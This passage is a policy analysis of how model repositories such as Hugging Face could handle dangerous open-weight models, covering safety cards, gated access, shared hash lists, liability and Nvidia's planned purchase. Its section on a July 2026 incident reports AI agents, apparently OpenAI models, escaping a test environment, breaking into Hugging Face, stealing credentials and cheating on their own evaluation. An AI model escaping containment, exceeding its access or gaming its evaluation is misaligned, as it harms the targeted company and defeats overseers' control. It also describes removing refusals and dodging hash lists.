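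Hosts could also require developers to publish their safety tests to stay on the site. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, but only 21.2% had a policy on acceptable use, and a model's popularity didn't predict how much safety information its card contained. Many cards included only a warning that the model might produce harmful content and described no tests. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that lists the models a new one derives from, how its developer trained it to behave, and how it performed in safety tests. An uploader could still lie on the card, but the host would then have a clear reason to remove the model.

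### Identity checks for biological models

Specialist virus models suit gated access because they have few legitimate users. The uploader or host would require an application, a trusted institution would confirm the applicant's identity and employer, and the host would record each download. A university can judge whether an applicant is a real virologist, which a repository's staff can't do. Many companies that make DNA to order already screen their customers, so a host might accept the same credentials.

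Vetting helps mainly by making leaks less likely. Suppose 300 people get the model. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of republishing it, the chance of at least one leak is 26%. If vetting cuts each person's chance to one in ten thousand, the chance of a leak falls to 3%. The host could also change a few insignificant digits in the weights of each person's copy to make leaks traceable, although two users could find the marks by comparing their copies.

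Lawmakers would also have to exempt gated research models from the American export rules, which probably cover a gated file but not a public one.

Restricting access to a model would not stop someone from training a similar one. NIST notes that existing controls on physical materials may matter far more than controls on models, and it recommends screening DNA orders. A duty on repositories would be a second barrier behind those physical controls.

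### A shared list of banned files

Hosts already share fingerprints of known child abuse images. They could do the same for models. A host that removed a file would add its hash and the reason to a shared list, and the others would check each new upload against that list.

Such a list could have caught many of the copies of Civitai's deleted models that appeared on Hugging Face, but only if Hugging Face had wanted to remove them. The list would therefore need to record why each model was listed, so that each host could apply only the categories that its own rules or the law required.

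If hosts shared a list of banned model hashes, they would have to keep it private. The volunteers who copied Civitai's models built a website that finds a copy from its hash, so people could use a public list to find copies of banned models. The volunteers could also evade the list by having their software change one digit in every file, which would change its hash. Many wouldn't bother at first, so the list would catch their copies, but it would probably become less effective as word spread. If one host listed a harmless model by mistake, all the hosts could remove it on the same day.

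### Less liability for hosts that follow a standard

Lawmakers could make hosts liable for harm from models they should have removed, but protect hosts that follow an approved standard. American copyright law similarly protects hosts that respond properly to infringement notices.

The protection matters because plain liability would lead to excessive removal. A host that thinks only about money will delete a model when

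p × L > V

A host saves money by deleting a model if the yearly chance of being held liable for it, multiplied by what a court would make the host pay, exceeds what the model earns in a year. Hugging Face's $150 million in annual revenue comes to about $50 for each of its 3 million models. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $100,000 judgment costs $100 a year on average, so deleting the model would save money. Most models earn less than $50, because the company's income comes largely from businesses that use a small part of the site. A host facing this calculation would delete security tools, medical image models and anything else its lawyers could imagine causing harm.

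A host that complies with an approved standard is very unlikely to be held liable, so it no longer gains by deleting doubtful models. This only works if the standard is specific. Almost any site could claim to have terms of service that reduce misuse, as NIST's draft recommends, so the standard should set response times and say which Spaces a host must test. In the United States, Congress would first have to remove some of the immunity that hosts have under Section 230, or it would have no protection to offer in return for compliance.

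### Which design suits which model

| Design | Adapter that imitates a real person | General image editor in a Space | Stripped hacking model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal on expert notice | Works for sexual adapters that someone finds, but slowly | Works well, since one test photograph can prove the case | Helps only if the body tests the original before release |
| Checks above a threshold | Misses nearly all of them, because adapters are small and may need few downloads to do harm | A popularity threshold would find the editors most people use | The best fit of the five, until smaller models catch up |
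| Identity checks | Little use, since a sexual adapter of a real person has no proper users to approve | Would deter some anonymous visitors | Little use while the original is free to download |
| Shared list | The best fit for unaltered copies | Little use, because the model itself is legitimate | Fails once someone compresses the file |
| Reduced liability | Useful if the standard includes hash checks | Useful if the standard requires filters and regular tests | Mostly protects the host from lawsuits |

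No design in the table does much about an image editor that someone runs at home. For hacking, the threshold check has an advantage over the others because it happens before anybody has the file. The host would still face an awkward choice, since refusing the model would also keep it from security staff who need it.

### What defenders needed in July 2026

In July 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent broke into part of the company's internal systems through a malicious dataset. The site processes datasets automatically, and this one exploited two flaws to run its own code on a company machine. From there the agent collected passwords and keys and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. The company found no sign that the agent had altered any public model, dataset or Space.

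The agent left a log of more than 17,000 events, and staff wanted AI models to sort through it. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. The job took hours instead of the days it would usually take, and the stolen passwords in the log never left the company.

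Stan (2026) reported in *American models broke into Hugging Face* that the attackers were two OpenAI models that had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged its system's part in the break-in, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nvidia to spend $13 billion on Hugging Face* (2026).

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew a broad lesson from the episode, telling Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, and he has opposed American restrictions on them before. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, concluded that American companies should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models will do. Hugging Face was more cautious in its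 own account, calling the blocked requests a gap to plan for and adding that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The episode is good evidence that defenders need a capable model that will read attack code, and that they benefit from running it themselves, but it gives little support for hosting abliterated models, whose refusals have been removed. Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 and doesn't mention removing the model's refusals, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2's safeguards posed little obstacle. A ban on abliterated copies would not have affected the investigation, though a ban on the original might have, unless staff already had a copy.

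If developers built stronger refusals into their open-weight models, a company under attack might find that the ordinary version refuses to help it too, and a version with the refusals removed would become useful for defense. Platforms could provide that version through identity checks, but only to companies that had applied beforehand, since no company wants to wait for approval during a break-in. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and prepare a model before they need it. A large firm could do that, but a small one without graphics cards or security staff probably couldn't, whatever the rules on downloads.

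A duty on repositories would not have prevented the attack either, because the attacking models were unreleased or hosted, and nobody had downloaded them from a public site. Delangue told Forlini that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails", but that was before anyone knew that the agent came from an American laboratory's own test.

### Research and restrictions that push use elsewhere

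Like Delangue, Casper and colleagues defend open weights, pointing out that DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. A rule that kept the original versions of strong models off repositories would end much of that work. A rule against copies with their refusals removed would hinder researchers less, because they can remove the refusals themselves in a few minutes. Criminals can do the same, so the rule would also be less effective.

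In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access can make AI use harder to monitor without making it much safer. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, worries about countries that cannot train large models or even rent enough computing power at home. If they lose open weights, he expects people to turn to unofficial copies or to foreign providers that answer to no Western regulator. He argues that more of the use would stay auditable if restriction came with "governed alternatives", such as subsidized access to a monitored service, than if it were imposed alone.

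Gomes's evidence is mostly indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organizations knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. These cases show that some people get around restrictions, but not how many others gave up. Evidence from Civitai and black markets suggests that committed users move elsewhere and casual ones often stop. His argument therefore applies strongly to hacking models and weakly to sexual adapters. He doesn't discuss the users of those adapters, and no government should want to provide them with an alternative.

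Gomes would put the main controls in the chips, which would produce a signed record of what they ran. He would also make platforms liable for hosting large deployments without such records. This could one day help with models too big for home computers, but it wouldn't cover the chips people already own, a problem he acknowledges.

### Nvidia as gatekeeper

A duty to keep out dangerous models would also give more power to whoever owns the repository. When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan in 2022, it had no content policy to apply, and the First Amendment doesn't protect uploaders from a private company's decisions. A well-written duty could help by requiring the company to publish its reasons and allow an outside appeal, but a vague one would give it a legal excuse for removing whatever it disliked.

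Nvidia will have the power to exclude models from Hugging Face if its purchase of the site goes through. Huang promised to keep the site open to every developer and said it would not require Nvidia's chips. But he also described Nvidia as the site's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models there, so it would be judging its competitors' models alongside its own. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raised the question of whether Nvidia would steer developers toward its own products. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). As of December 4, 2026, Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according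 to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

Nvidia probably has a commercial interest in removing too few models. It sells the chips that run open models, so it gains when more people download them. In July, according to Huang, it joined more than 200 companies and organizations in signing an open letter in favor of open weights. Nvidia can afford to do more, since the deal sets aside up to $1 billion to keep Hugging Face's employees, while testing 500 large models might cost $5 million. Its conflict of interest is a good reason to let an outside body decide which models are dangerous, using the same tests for Nvidia's own models, and leave Nvidia to carry out the decisions.

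### How far the duty would reach

Chinese developers' models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2026, more than any other country's, according to Delangue's figures in Stan's article. Delangue attributes this to Chinese laboratories building openly on each other's work while American ones work "in silos", an explanation that favors Hugging Face's business of hosting open models. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, and most downloads are probably of small, harmless models. But the strongest open-weight models are also Chinese, so a duty to keep out models that are dangerous for hacking would affect them first.

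A duty on platforms would give Western governments some influence over foreign developers that they otherwise lack. Neither Washington nor Brussels can easily make Z.ai test a model before releasing it, but either could require Hugging Face to ask for the test results. Chinese companies that want foreign customers might well supply them. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy to get back into South Korea's app stores, even though the South Korean regulator had no power over the company's laboratories in China.

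The same 41% gives Hugging Face a reason to resist. If the largest Chinese developers left rather than accept the condition, the site could lose a large part of its traffic. Those developers could keep publishing on ModelScope, and some Western users would follow them there. If the condition required only a standard set of hacking tests on very large models, it would be easy enough to meet that developers might stay. They would leave if they had to make refusals permanent, because nobody knows how to do that.
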